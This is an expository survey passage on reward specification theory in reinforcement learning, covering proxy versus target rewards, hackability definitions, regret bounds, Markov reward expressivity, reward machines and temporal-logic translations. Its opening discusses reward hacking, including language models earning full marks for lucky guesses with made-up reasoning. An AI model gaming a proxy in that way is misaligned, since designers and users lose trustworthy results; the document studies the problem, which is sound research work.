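# When does maximizing a proxy reward provably optimize the intended specification?

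## Rewards, specifications and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, the training system scores what happened with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behavior toward whatever earns more reward. In most applications the reward only approximates what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with large language models. Human judgments are expensive and noisy, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, have another AI system do the judging, or run an automatic check such as a unit test. Each of these scores leaves something out. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks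 to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. The target objective is what the designer wants to maximize, which may be a true reward that nobody can measure easily or the probability of meeting a precise specification. Some theorems show that maximizing the proxy achieves the target in some settings, and others show that it can't. These results depend heavily on what "achieves" means, and making that precise requires some formal definitions.

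### Decision processes and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and transition probabilities. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the process moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ attaches a number to each such transition. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; a memoryless policy looks only at the current state, while a general one may use everything that has happened so far. Following a policy forever produces a run, an infinite sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$

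The learner usually doesn't know the transition probabilities $P$, also called the dynamics. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) models this with a simulator that lets the learner reset to the starting state, or take an action and observe a sampled next state. A designer who writes a reward before training therefore has to write one that works without knowledge of $P$.

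There are two common ways to turn a stream of rewards into one number. The discounted return weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the expectation

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, and a single reward of 1 at step 50 is worth about 0.005. The long-run average (or limit-average) return instead takes the mean reward over the first $T$ steps and lets $T$ grow:

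$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \liminf_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The definition uses the limit inferior because the averages may not converge. Rewards over any finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average. For example, a policy that earns 1 per step for a million steps and nothing afterwards has an average of 0, although its discounted return is nearly the maximum.

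### Return is linear in visits

Discounted return has a second form, on which most of the theory of proxy rewards rests. For a given policy, add up the discounted probabilities of each transition:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ s_{t+1}=s' \mid \pi).$$

This table of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. Its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$; *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a factor of $1-\gamma$ in the definition so that they sum to 1, which changes nothing of substance. Now write out the expectation in $J(\pi)$ step by step and collect the terms that share a transition:

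$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a,s'} \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a, s_{t+1}=s' \mid \pi)\, R(s,a,s') = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta^\pi(s,a,s')\, R(s,a,s').$$

The return is a dot product. The policy and the dynamics enter only through $\eta^\pi$ and the designer's choice of reward only through $R$.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the occupancy measures of all policies in a finite MDP form a convex polytope, and that each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so finding the best policy is a linear program. The reward defines a direction, and a policy is optimal if its occupancy measure lies as far in that direction as the polytope allows. At least one corner always meets this condition, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Replacing the target reward with a proxy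 can change the direction but leaves the polytope the same.

It also follows that if the agent tosses a coin once, at the start, and then follows either $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ for the whole run, its value under every reward is the average of the two policies' values. This differs from blending their action probabilities at each step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hallway, where a single coin toss between "always left" and "always right" sends the agent to one end or the other, while choosing left or right afresh at each step keeps it moving back and forth around the middle.

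### Specifications and temporal logic

Some goals, such as "never enter the nursery", are conditions on the whole run and do not look like sums of rewards. To state such goals, the designer labels each state with the propositions that are true in it (*nursery*, *obstacle*, *goal*), so a run produces an infinite sequence of labels. A specification is a set of acceptable label sequences, and the value of a policy is the probability that its run produces one of them. A policy that stays out of the nursery in 97 of 100 runs has value 0.97.

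Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying computer programs, is the usual language for writing specifications down. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- Next, written $\mathsf{X}\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true one step from now. If a traffic light is amber, then next it is red.
- Until, written $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$: $\psi$ stays true until $\varphi$ becomes true, and $\varphi$ does become true. A robot touches no obstacle until it reaches its target.
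- Eventually, written $\mathsf{F}\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at some point. A car reaches the top of the hill.
- Always, written $\mathsf{G}\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at every step. A pole balanced on a cart stays up.

The car and the pole are standard control problems that Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) translate into LTL in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. LTL operators can be combined, so $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ means that a pendulum eventually swings up and stays up forever, and $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,g$ means that the agent visits $g$ infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the goal of visiting a petrol station exactly once, written as $(\neg p)\,\mathsf{U}\,(p \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{G}\neg p)$. This formula means that the car is not at a petrol station until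 some step when it is, and is never at one again from the next step on. Whether a visit meets or violates this goal depends on whether the car has already made one, so a reward that tracks the goal may need its own finite memory, which makes it a reward machine. Every LTL goal is also an omega-regular goal, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognize on infinite runs, and many theorems cover that larger class.

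Most LTL goals have an infinite horizon. Two steps are enough to check whether $a$ is true now and at the next step, but no finite run can prove that the car will never get up the hill or that the pole will never fall. A success at step 1,000 also counts in full toward $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, whereas a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks a reward at that step to almost nothing. So the probability of satisfying a specification, unlike the expected discounted reward, is not in general a linear function of the discounted occupancy measure.

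### What a guarantee can promise

Suppose that a learner chooses among three policies, with these values:

| Policy | Target value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

A is the best policy for both the proxy and the target, so the simplest kind of guarantee holds: every policy that is optimal for the proxy is optimal for the target. When the target is a specification and the dynamics are unknown, Alur and colleagues require this to hold for all possible transition probabilities $P$. Their optimality-preserving translation constructs the proxy from the states, actions, labels and specification, without using $P$. The guarantee covers only exactly optimal policies, so it is useful only with an optimizer that finds one.

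Learning from samples rarely finds the exact maximum of the proxy. A learner that comes within 1 of the maximum proxy value of 5 may return C, which has a proxy value of 4 and a target value of 0. B has the lowest proxy value of the three, though its target value is almost as high as A's. Even when the proxy and the target have the same best policy, this doesn't constrain how the proxy ranks the other policies.

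A robust translation partly fixes this. It requires that for every loss $\varepsilon > 0$ on the target that the designer is willing to accept, there is a tolerance $\varepsilon' > 0$ such that every policy within $\varepsilon'$ of the proxy's optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's. An exactly optimal policy is within every tolerance, so a robust translation also preserves optimality. In the table, only A is within a tolerance below 1 of the proxy's optimum. If the learner can also choose between policies at random, then playing C with probability $q$ and A otherwise gives a proxy value of $5-q$ and a target value of $10-10q$, so the loss on the target is ten times the loss on the proxy. To lose at most 0.5 on the target, the learner has to come within 0.05 of the proxy's optimum.

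That calculation used the table, which a learner doesn't have. Alur and colleagues' definition lets the tolerance depend on the dynamics. In an environment where C has a proxy value of 4.999, allowing a shortfall of 0.001 is enough to admit C. Robustness means that some sufficient accuracy exists in each environment, but the learner may be unable to tell when it has reached that accuracy.

A guarantee can require two rewards to agree on every comparison between policies, not only on which policies are optimal. Two rewards induce the same ordering of policies if, for every pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$, one reward values $\pi'$ at least as highly as $\pi$ exactly when the other does. Any step that improves the proxy then improves the target, whatever path the optimizer takes and wherever it stops. The example fails this test because the target order is A, B, C and the proxy order is A, C, B. This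 guarantee covers all policies but usually only one set of dynamics. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) characterizes it for a given transition function, and two rewards that order policies alike under one such function may disagree under another. An ordering also doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. If the proxy is the target divided by 1,000, the two orderings are identical, yet a learner within 0.01 of the proxy's optimum may still return C and lose all 10 on the target.

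Skalse, Howe and colleagues define a looser condition. They call a pair of rewards unhackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if no change of policy within the set raises one reward and lowers the other. They assume nothing about how the optimizer moves through the set. The pair in the table is hackable, because switching from B to C raises the proxy from 1 to 4 and lowers the target from 9 to 0. Proxy values of 5, 5 and 4 would make the pair unhackable, because ties are allowed, but a learner might then settle on B, whose target value is one unit lower than A's. Allowing ties also makes a constant proxy unhackable with any target, even though it is useless for choosing between policies.

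Whether a proxy and target are hackable depends on the set of policies. Suppose the proxy values are still 5, 5 and 4, but the learner can now randomize, playing A with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.05. This mixture has a proxy value of 4.95 and a target value of 9.5. Moving from it to B raises the proxy value to 5 but lowers the target value to 9, so the pair is hackable even though it was unhackable over the original three policies.

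None of these conditions puts a number on the damage. For that one needs regret, the best achievable value of the target minus the value that the chosen policy achieves: 0 for A, 1 for B and 10 for C. The basic bound takes one line. Write $J$ for target value and $\tilde J$ for proxy value, and suppose that the two differ by at most $\Delta$ for every policy. If $\pi^*$ is best for the target and the learner returns $\hat\pi$, within $\varepsilon'$ of the proxy's optimum, then

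$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[\tilde J(\pi^*) + \Delta\big] - \big[\tilde J(\hat\pi) - \Delta\big] \;\le\; 2\Delta + \varepsilon'.$$

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives regret bounds in this way, using the distance between two rewards to bound the difference in policy values, and that difference to bound regret. Because policy values are linear in the reward, if the rewards differ by at most $e$ on every transition, then $\Delta$ is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the dynamics. With $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an exact optimizer of the proxy has a regret of at most 2, on a scale where a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100. The bound can also be too loose to be informative. In the table, the values differ by as much as 8, so the bound on regret is 16, although the worst available policy loses only 10.

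Bounds on regret differ in which policies they cover. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that EPIC, an earlier distance between rewards, came with a bound for optimal policies only. Their own distance comes with a bound on how much target value can be lost by switching from one policy to any other that scores at least as well on the proxy. For the three policies, this bound would have to allow for the loss of 9 in going from B to C, which a bound for optimal policies only does not cover. The drawback is that their distance depends on the transition function.

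Other guarantees hold only for a particular way of optimizing. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the point where further gains on the proxy start to reduce target value. The guarantee doesn't cover an optimizer that continues past that point. Guarantees can also differ in the benchmark they use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking when the optimized policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy the designer began with. By that standard, C counts as reward hacking if the designer began with B, but none of the three policies does if the designer began with C, whose target value is 0.

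## Which goals a reward can express, and when memory is needed

The guarantees above assume that the designer has a suitable reward to offer, and for some goals none exists. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current transition and not on anything earlier. They consider three ways to state a task:

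- a set of acceptable deterministic policies, all of which the reward must make optimal while making every other policy worse;
- an ordering of policies, which the expected returns must match;
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which the trajectories' returns must match.

For each type, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward. Their simplest example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always up, always down, always left, always right), and no Markov reward ranks those four above all others.

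### A failure that follows from linearity

A smaller version shows why. Suppose the environment alternates between two states, $x$ and $y$, whatever the agent does. The agent chooses action 1 or 2 in each, and the task is to choose the same action in both. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the policy that takes action $i$ in $x$ and $j$ in $y$, so that $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are acceptable. Actions don't affect which state comes next, so all four policies have the same discounted numbers of visits, $d_x$ and $d_y$. If $r_x(i)$ and $r_y(j)$ are the expected rewards for the two choices, then

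$$J(\pi_{ij}) = d_x\, r_x(i) + d_y\, r_y(j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\pi_{11}) + J(\pi_{22}) = J(\pi_{12}) + J(\pi_{21}).$$

If $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ both achieve the optimal value $V$, the right-hand side equals $2V$. Neither of its terms can exceed $V$, so both equal $V$, and the two unacceptable policies are also optimal. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, because if both had higher values than the unacceptable policies, the two sums couldn't be equal. Abel and colleagues prove the same result with the acceptable and unacceptable policies swapped, so that the task is to choose a different action in each state.

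Some tasks become expressible under the looser standard. If only $\pi_{22}$ is unacceptable, a reward that gives $\pi_{11}$ a value of 10 and each mixed policy a value of 9 gives $\pi_{22}$ a value of 8, which ranks it last. But if the three acceptable policies must have equal values, $\pi_{22}$ has the same value too.

### Testing a given task

Linearity also lets us test whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and of each of its unacceptable neighbors, meaning policies that differ from it in exactly one state. All acceptable policies must have the same return, and every neighbor's return must be at least $\varepsilon$ lower. Each return is the dot product of the unknown rewards with a known occupancy measure, so these constraints are linear. A linear program then finds the rewards that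 maximize $\varepsilon$. A suitable reward exists only if this maximum is positive, in which case the program's solution is one.

Checking the neighbors is enough because a series of one-state changes, each raising the return, leads from any suboptimal policy to an optimal one. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbor before it enters the acceptable set, so every unacceptable policy scores no higher than some neighbor.

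The test runs in time polynomial in the length of the task description, but that description can be long. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are already $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies to order. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward is restricted to a finite set of values, such as 0 and 1. The test also requires the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know the dynamics.

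Inexpressible tasks are also common, at least in small examples. In one experiment, each task was a random set of acceptable policies in an environment with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The proportion of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Axioms for a reward to exist

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. A goal, for them, is a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They show that a Markov reward represents the goal exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

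- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: a preference for $A$ over $B$ survives when both are mixed with the same chance of $C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same transition $t$ in front of $A$ and $B$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

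Under these axioms there is a utility $u$ with $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the transition $t$ added in front. The discount $\gamma(t)$ may vary between transitions, so ordinary discounting also requires $\gamma(t)$ to be constant.

The same-action task violates the last axiom. The designer prefers action 1 in $y$ after action 1 in $x$, but the preference reverses after action 2 in $x$. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference, but can't reverse it. The first four axioms alone still guarantee a reward, but not necessarily a Markov one. The reward for transition $t$ after history $h$ is the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require remembering all of it.

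Goals with constraints can violate the independence axiom, and adding memory doesn't fix this. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected safety margin at 0 or above. Plan $A$ makes 1 delivery with a margin of 0, and plan $B$ makes 4 with a margin of −1, so the designer prefers $A$. Plan $C$ makes no deliveries and has a margin of 1. If each plan is mixed equally with $C$, the mixture with $A$ averages 0.5 deliveries and the mixture with $B$ averages 2. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the designer now prefers the one with $B$.

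### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Whether a reward can express a task also depends on how much of the task's ordering of policies the reward must reproduce. To make any single deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other. Since training rarely finds the exact optimum, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to order all policies correctly. They prove limits for three kinds of task.

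Some goals combine several rewards into a single objective. If a Markov reward orders policies as the combined objective does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So, except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward can't express strict priorities between rewards, maximizing the worst score across rewards, or constraints. For example, suppose policy $\pi_1$ earns 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and $\pi_2$ does the opposite. Each has a worst score of 0, but tossing a coin at the start to choose between them gives an expected 0.5 on both rewards, so maximizing the worst score ranks the coin toss above either policy. Under any single reward, the coin toss has the average value of the two policies, so it can't beat both.

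The same argument applies to every score computed from individual runs, including scores with memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives and gives a related example. A designer wants an outcome to occur with probability at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that. A policy that always achieves the outcome should therefore tie with one that tosses a fair coin to choose between always and never achieving it, and both should rank above a policy that never achieves it. But any expected score that ranks "always" above "never" puts the coin toss strictly between them, so it can't produce the tie.

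Risk aversion is different because memory can help express it. A plan that reliably returns 5 has a lower mean than one that returns 11 or 0 with equal chance, but a cautious designer may prefer it. Scoring each run by the square root of its return would express this preference, giving 2.24 for the safe plan and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can score runs this way. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, their returns differ only by rescaling and shifting. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, a Markov reward can apply other transformations, because each state has only one possible history and so already contains the necessary memory. In other environments, a reward with memory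 can track the return so far and give the change in its square root at each step. Finite memory is enough if that running total takes only finitely many values.

Their third kind, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Any such task has a suitable reward in each environment, but no single reward works for all transition probabilities unless the task's dependence on them is trivial. Memory doesn't help either. Suppose the designer awards 1 point for entering a storeroom and subtracts 2 if there is no way back out. A robot that enters and stays there produces the same run whether or not the door would have opened. The designer prefers this run to staying outside if the door would open, and prefers staying outside if it wouldn't, but any score computed from the run ranks the two options the same way in both cases.

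### Reward machines and the product MDP

Memory solves the same-action problem. If a reward function stores the last action and returns 1 whenever the next action matches it, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ receive 1 at every step after the first, and the mixed policies receive nothing. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes writing such rewards as finite-state machines that the learner can inspect. A reward machine has a finite set $U$ of memory states, a starting state $u_0$, a rule $\delta_u$ for updating the memory and a rule $\delta_r$ for assigning rewards.

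Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, use the example of a warehouse robot that must pick up a box and then deliver it. Suppose the robot's state records only its location. A Markov reward then has to pay the same amount for arriving at the delivery point with or without the box. A machine with three memory states, "not collected", "collected" and "delivered", can tell the two apart. At each step:

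1. The agent observes the location $s$ and memory state $u$, and chooses an action $a$.
2. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$.
3. A labeling function lists the propositions that are true of this transition, such as "at the shelf" or "at the delivery point".
4. The machine moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, \text{labels})$ and pays the reward that $\delta_r$ attaches to this move.
5. The agent observes $(s',u')$ and chooses again.

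If the robot reaches the delivery point before collecting the box, the memory stays at "not collected" and the machine outputs a reward of 0. Collecting the box changes the memory to "collected". Reaching the delivery point then changes it to "delivered", and the machine outputs a reward of 1.

The pairs $(s,u)$ are the states of the product MDP. Its transition probability from $(s,u)$ to $(s',u')$ is $P(s,a,s')$ if the machine's rule gives $u'$ as the next memory state, and 0 otherwise. The reward is Markov on these pairs, so everything in the previous section about occupancy measures and optimal policies applies to the product. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove for their version of the construction that a memoryless policy on the product is enough. The learner doesn't need to know $P$, because it can sample a step from the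 original environment and update the memory itself. The drawback is a larger state space. For example, a warehouse with 1,000 locations becomes a product with 3,000 states.

According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines match regular expressions in the goals they can express, so they can't express the goals on infinite runs that LTL can. This compares the formalisms by which label sequences they can pick out. Subramani and colleagues instead compare them by which orderings of policies they can express, and find that each can express some orderings the other can't. In a deterministic environment, an LTL formula gives each deterministic policy a value of 0 or 1, so it can't strictly rank three of them, while numerical rewards can.

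### Goals decided within a finite run

Many tasks end after finitely many steps, and for these a simple reward is exactly right. Olivieri and colleagues note that most work on logical rewards uses LTL on finite traces, which has the same operators as LTL but judges runs that end. A standard algorithm turns a formula $\varphi$ in this logic into a finite automaton that ends in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies $\varphi$. Use the automaton as the memory, pay 1 at the end of the run if it is in an accepting state, pay 0 otherwise, and don't discount. The total reward $G$ is then 1 for a run that satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 for any other, so

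$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = 1\cdot \Pr_\pi(\varphi) + 0\cdot\big(1-\Pr_\pi(\varphi)\big) = \Pr_\pi(\varphi).$$

The proxy and the target are equal for every policy and all transition probabilities, so a policy within 0.01 of the best return is also within 0.01 of the best probability of success. If the run ends at a fixed time, the state should also include the number of steps left, since the best action may depend on it.

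Small changes to the reward break the equality. Adalat and Belardinelli describe a standard construction that gives a reward of 1 at every step when the automaton is in an accepting state. Suppose a run lasts ten steps and continues after acceptance. A policy that reaches the goal at step 1 half the time and otherwise fails gets an average total reward of 5, while one that always reaches it at step 9 gets only 2. Giving the reward only once, when the policy first reaches the goal, fixes this, but discounting can then cause a similar error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that always succeeds after 10 steps has an expected reward of about 0.35, while one that succeeds after one step with 60% probability has 0.54.

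The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the labeling function registers a delivery when the robot has only come near the delivery point, the expected return equals the probability of coming near it. Olivieri and colleagues criticize the usual practice of hand-coding these functions for each task. They instead write conditions on position, weight and object identity directly into the formula, so that a general-purpose solver can check them.

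### Robustness scores

A reward that arrives only at the end gives a learner little feedback, so some researchers replace the yes-or-no reward with a degree of success. Signal temporal logic (STL), which states goals about real-valued measurements with time limits, provides such a measure, called a robustness score. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the rules for computing it. The score of a condition $f > b$ is $f - b$. An "and" takes the smaller of two scores and an "or" takes the larger, while "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. If a car must always stay more than 2 meters from the one ahead and its smallest gap is 2.5 meters, the score is 0.5. A run satisfies the goal if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

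The sign of the final score shows whether a run satisfied the goal, but maximizing the average score can favor a plan that satisfies it less often. For example, a plan that always scores +1 has a mean of 1 and always satisfies the goal, while a plan that scores +10 or −1 with equal chance has a mean of 4.5 but satisfies it only half the time. Giving a reward of 1 for a positive final score and 0 for a negative one restores the right ranking, but makes the reward sparse.

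Adalat and Belardinelli use graded scores between 0 and 1 to give feedback during a run, and report that these do at least as well as yes-or-no rewards on a graded measure of task completion. That result doesn't show which reward leads to full completion more often. A policy that always scores 0.6 has a higher mean score than one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but if only a score of 1 counts as finishing the task, the first policy never finishes it.

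For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, aim for a high probability of satisfaction and use expected robustness only to evaluate the results. Robustness also requires memory, since a minimum or maximum over time depends on earlier measurements. They build a reward machine whose memory includes clock values, and prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the goal with probability 1. The theorem does not cover policies with a lower return, which may be all of them in an environment where nothing guarantees success. In their simulations, the method satisfied long-horizon goals more often than training on robustness scores did.

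Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead use robustness to trigger events inside a reward machine, for instance when the score of a short-term condition passes a threshold. The machine's rules then set the reward for each event. Their framework can run several machines at once and adds their rewards with fixed weights. Skalse and Abate's theorem therefore applies to the combination, so no choice of weights gives one machine's task strict priority over another's, except in degenerate cases.

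## Turning temporal-logic goals into discounted or reachability rewards

A reward of 1 for success at the end of a run doesn't work for a goal such as "visit the charger infinitely often", because no finite run determines whether the goal is met. The agent has to be rewarded for signs of progress along the way, and these rewards must be set so that the policy with the highest return is the one most likely to succeed.

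### Automata that read infinite runs

Most translations start from an automaton that reads the run's labels forever and moves between finitely many states. It never stops, so whether it accepts a run depends on which transitions it takes infinitely often. There are two common acceptance rules:

- A Büchi automaton marks some transitions as accepting. It accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.
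- A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs $(B_i, G_i)$ of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in $G_i$ infinitely often and transitions in $B_i$ only finitely often.

For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,g$, a Büchi automaton needs only one state, with an accepting transition whenever it reads $g$. For $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$ (from some step on, $a$ is always true), a Rabin automaton needs only one pair, where $G$ contains the transitions that read $a$ and $B$ contains all others.

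An automaton is deterministic if its current state and the next label allow only one transition. Deterministic Rabin automata can recognize every omega-regular goal, but deterministic Büchi automata can't recognize $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$. If one could, it would have to take an accepting transition whenever $a$ held for long enough, because a run satisfies the goal if $a$ holds forever after some point. We could then build a run that repeats $a$ until the automaton takes an accepting transition, includes one label without $a$, and repeats this pattern forever. The automaton would accept this run because it takes infinitely many accepting transitions, but the run violates the goal because $a$ keeps failing.

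A Büchi automaton can recognize this goal if it is nondeterministic. At each step it can stay in its first state or jump to a second, where reading $a$ is accepting and any other label leads to a dead end. A run satisfies $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,a$ exactly when some choice of jump time avoids the dead end. In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but not the environment's, so the agent learns when to take it. Such an automaton is limit-deterministic, meaning it has no choices left once it enters the part that contains the accepting transitions. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one agent on many LTL tasks, uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata because an algorithm can build one for any LTL formula.

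Some guessing automata don't work for this purpose. Suppose an automaton must guess the result of each coin toss in advance and rejects the run after a wrong guess. It accepts every sequence of heads and tails, because for each sequence some series of guesses is right, but an agent that has to make the guesses will fail with probability 1. With a suitable limit-deterministic automaton, the agent can delay the jump until it has reached a set of states that it will never leave, and by then it no longer needs to predict anything.

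### Two counterexamples

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim et al., 2014) derives rewards directly from a deterministic Rabin automaton. Each acceptance pair $(G_i, B_i)$ gets its own reward function, which is positive in $G_i$, negative in $B_i$ and zero elsewhere. The designer trains one policy per pair on discounted reward, then checks which policies satisfy the goal. Its theorem states that if some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, this procedure finds one, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

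Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner. One neighboring cell has the label $g_0$, the other has $g_1$, and the opposite corner has $b$. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it at random to one of the two adjacent cells. The goal is

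$$\big(\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,g_0 \,\lor\, \mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,g_1\big) \,\land\, \mathsf{G}\neg b,$$

so the agent should settle in either labeled neighbor and never enter $b$. Going once and then resting achieves this with certainty.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in $g_0$ and another for settling in $g_1$. Under the rewards for the $g_0$ pair, an agent that lands in $g_1$ earns nothing by staying, so it moves on. If "go" is equally likely to take either direction, it returns to the start half the time and enters $b$ the other half. Let $V$ be the agent's probability of settling in $g_0$. Then

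$$V = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \tfrac23.$$

By symmetry, the other pair also gives $2/3$. If "go" moves along the row with probability $p$, the two pairs give $1/(2-p)$ and $1/(1+p)$, both below 1 when $0 < p < 1$. The proof by Sadigh and colleagues relies on a proposition, stated without proof, that a policy satisfying the goal with probability 1 can always use the same pair wherever it ends up. In the square, the right policy ends up in $g_0$ on some runs and in $g_1$ on others, which require different pairs.

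A Büchi automaton has no pairs to choose between, but rewarding its accepting transitions can still favor the wrong policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for each accepting transition. One policy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. Another has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step forever and a 0.5 probability of never taking any. The first satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ their expected returns are about 10 and 50. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 multiplies both returns by roughly the same factor, so the second policy's return stays about five times as large.

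Hahn and colleagues demonstrate this problem in a four-cell environment where the goal is to visit $g$ infinitely often and never enter $b$. One action guarantees success. Another is a gamble that, with probability $p$, reaches a cell where the agent can collect rewards more often. The policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble whenever $p > 1/2$. The automaton for this goal is deterministic and has a single Rabin pair with an empty $B$, so neither penalties nor guessing causes the failure. It occurs because the reward counts how often the automaton takes accepting transitions, whereas the goal only requires that it never stops taking them.

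### Repair by a sink

Hahn and colleagues remove the advantage of frequent acceptance by rewarding the agent at most once. They add a sink state $t$, which the agent can't leave, to the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Each accepting transition leads to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$, and otherwise the run continues as before. The agent maximizes its probability of reaching $t$. The designer can run this modified process without knowing the environment's transition probabilities by tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition.

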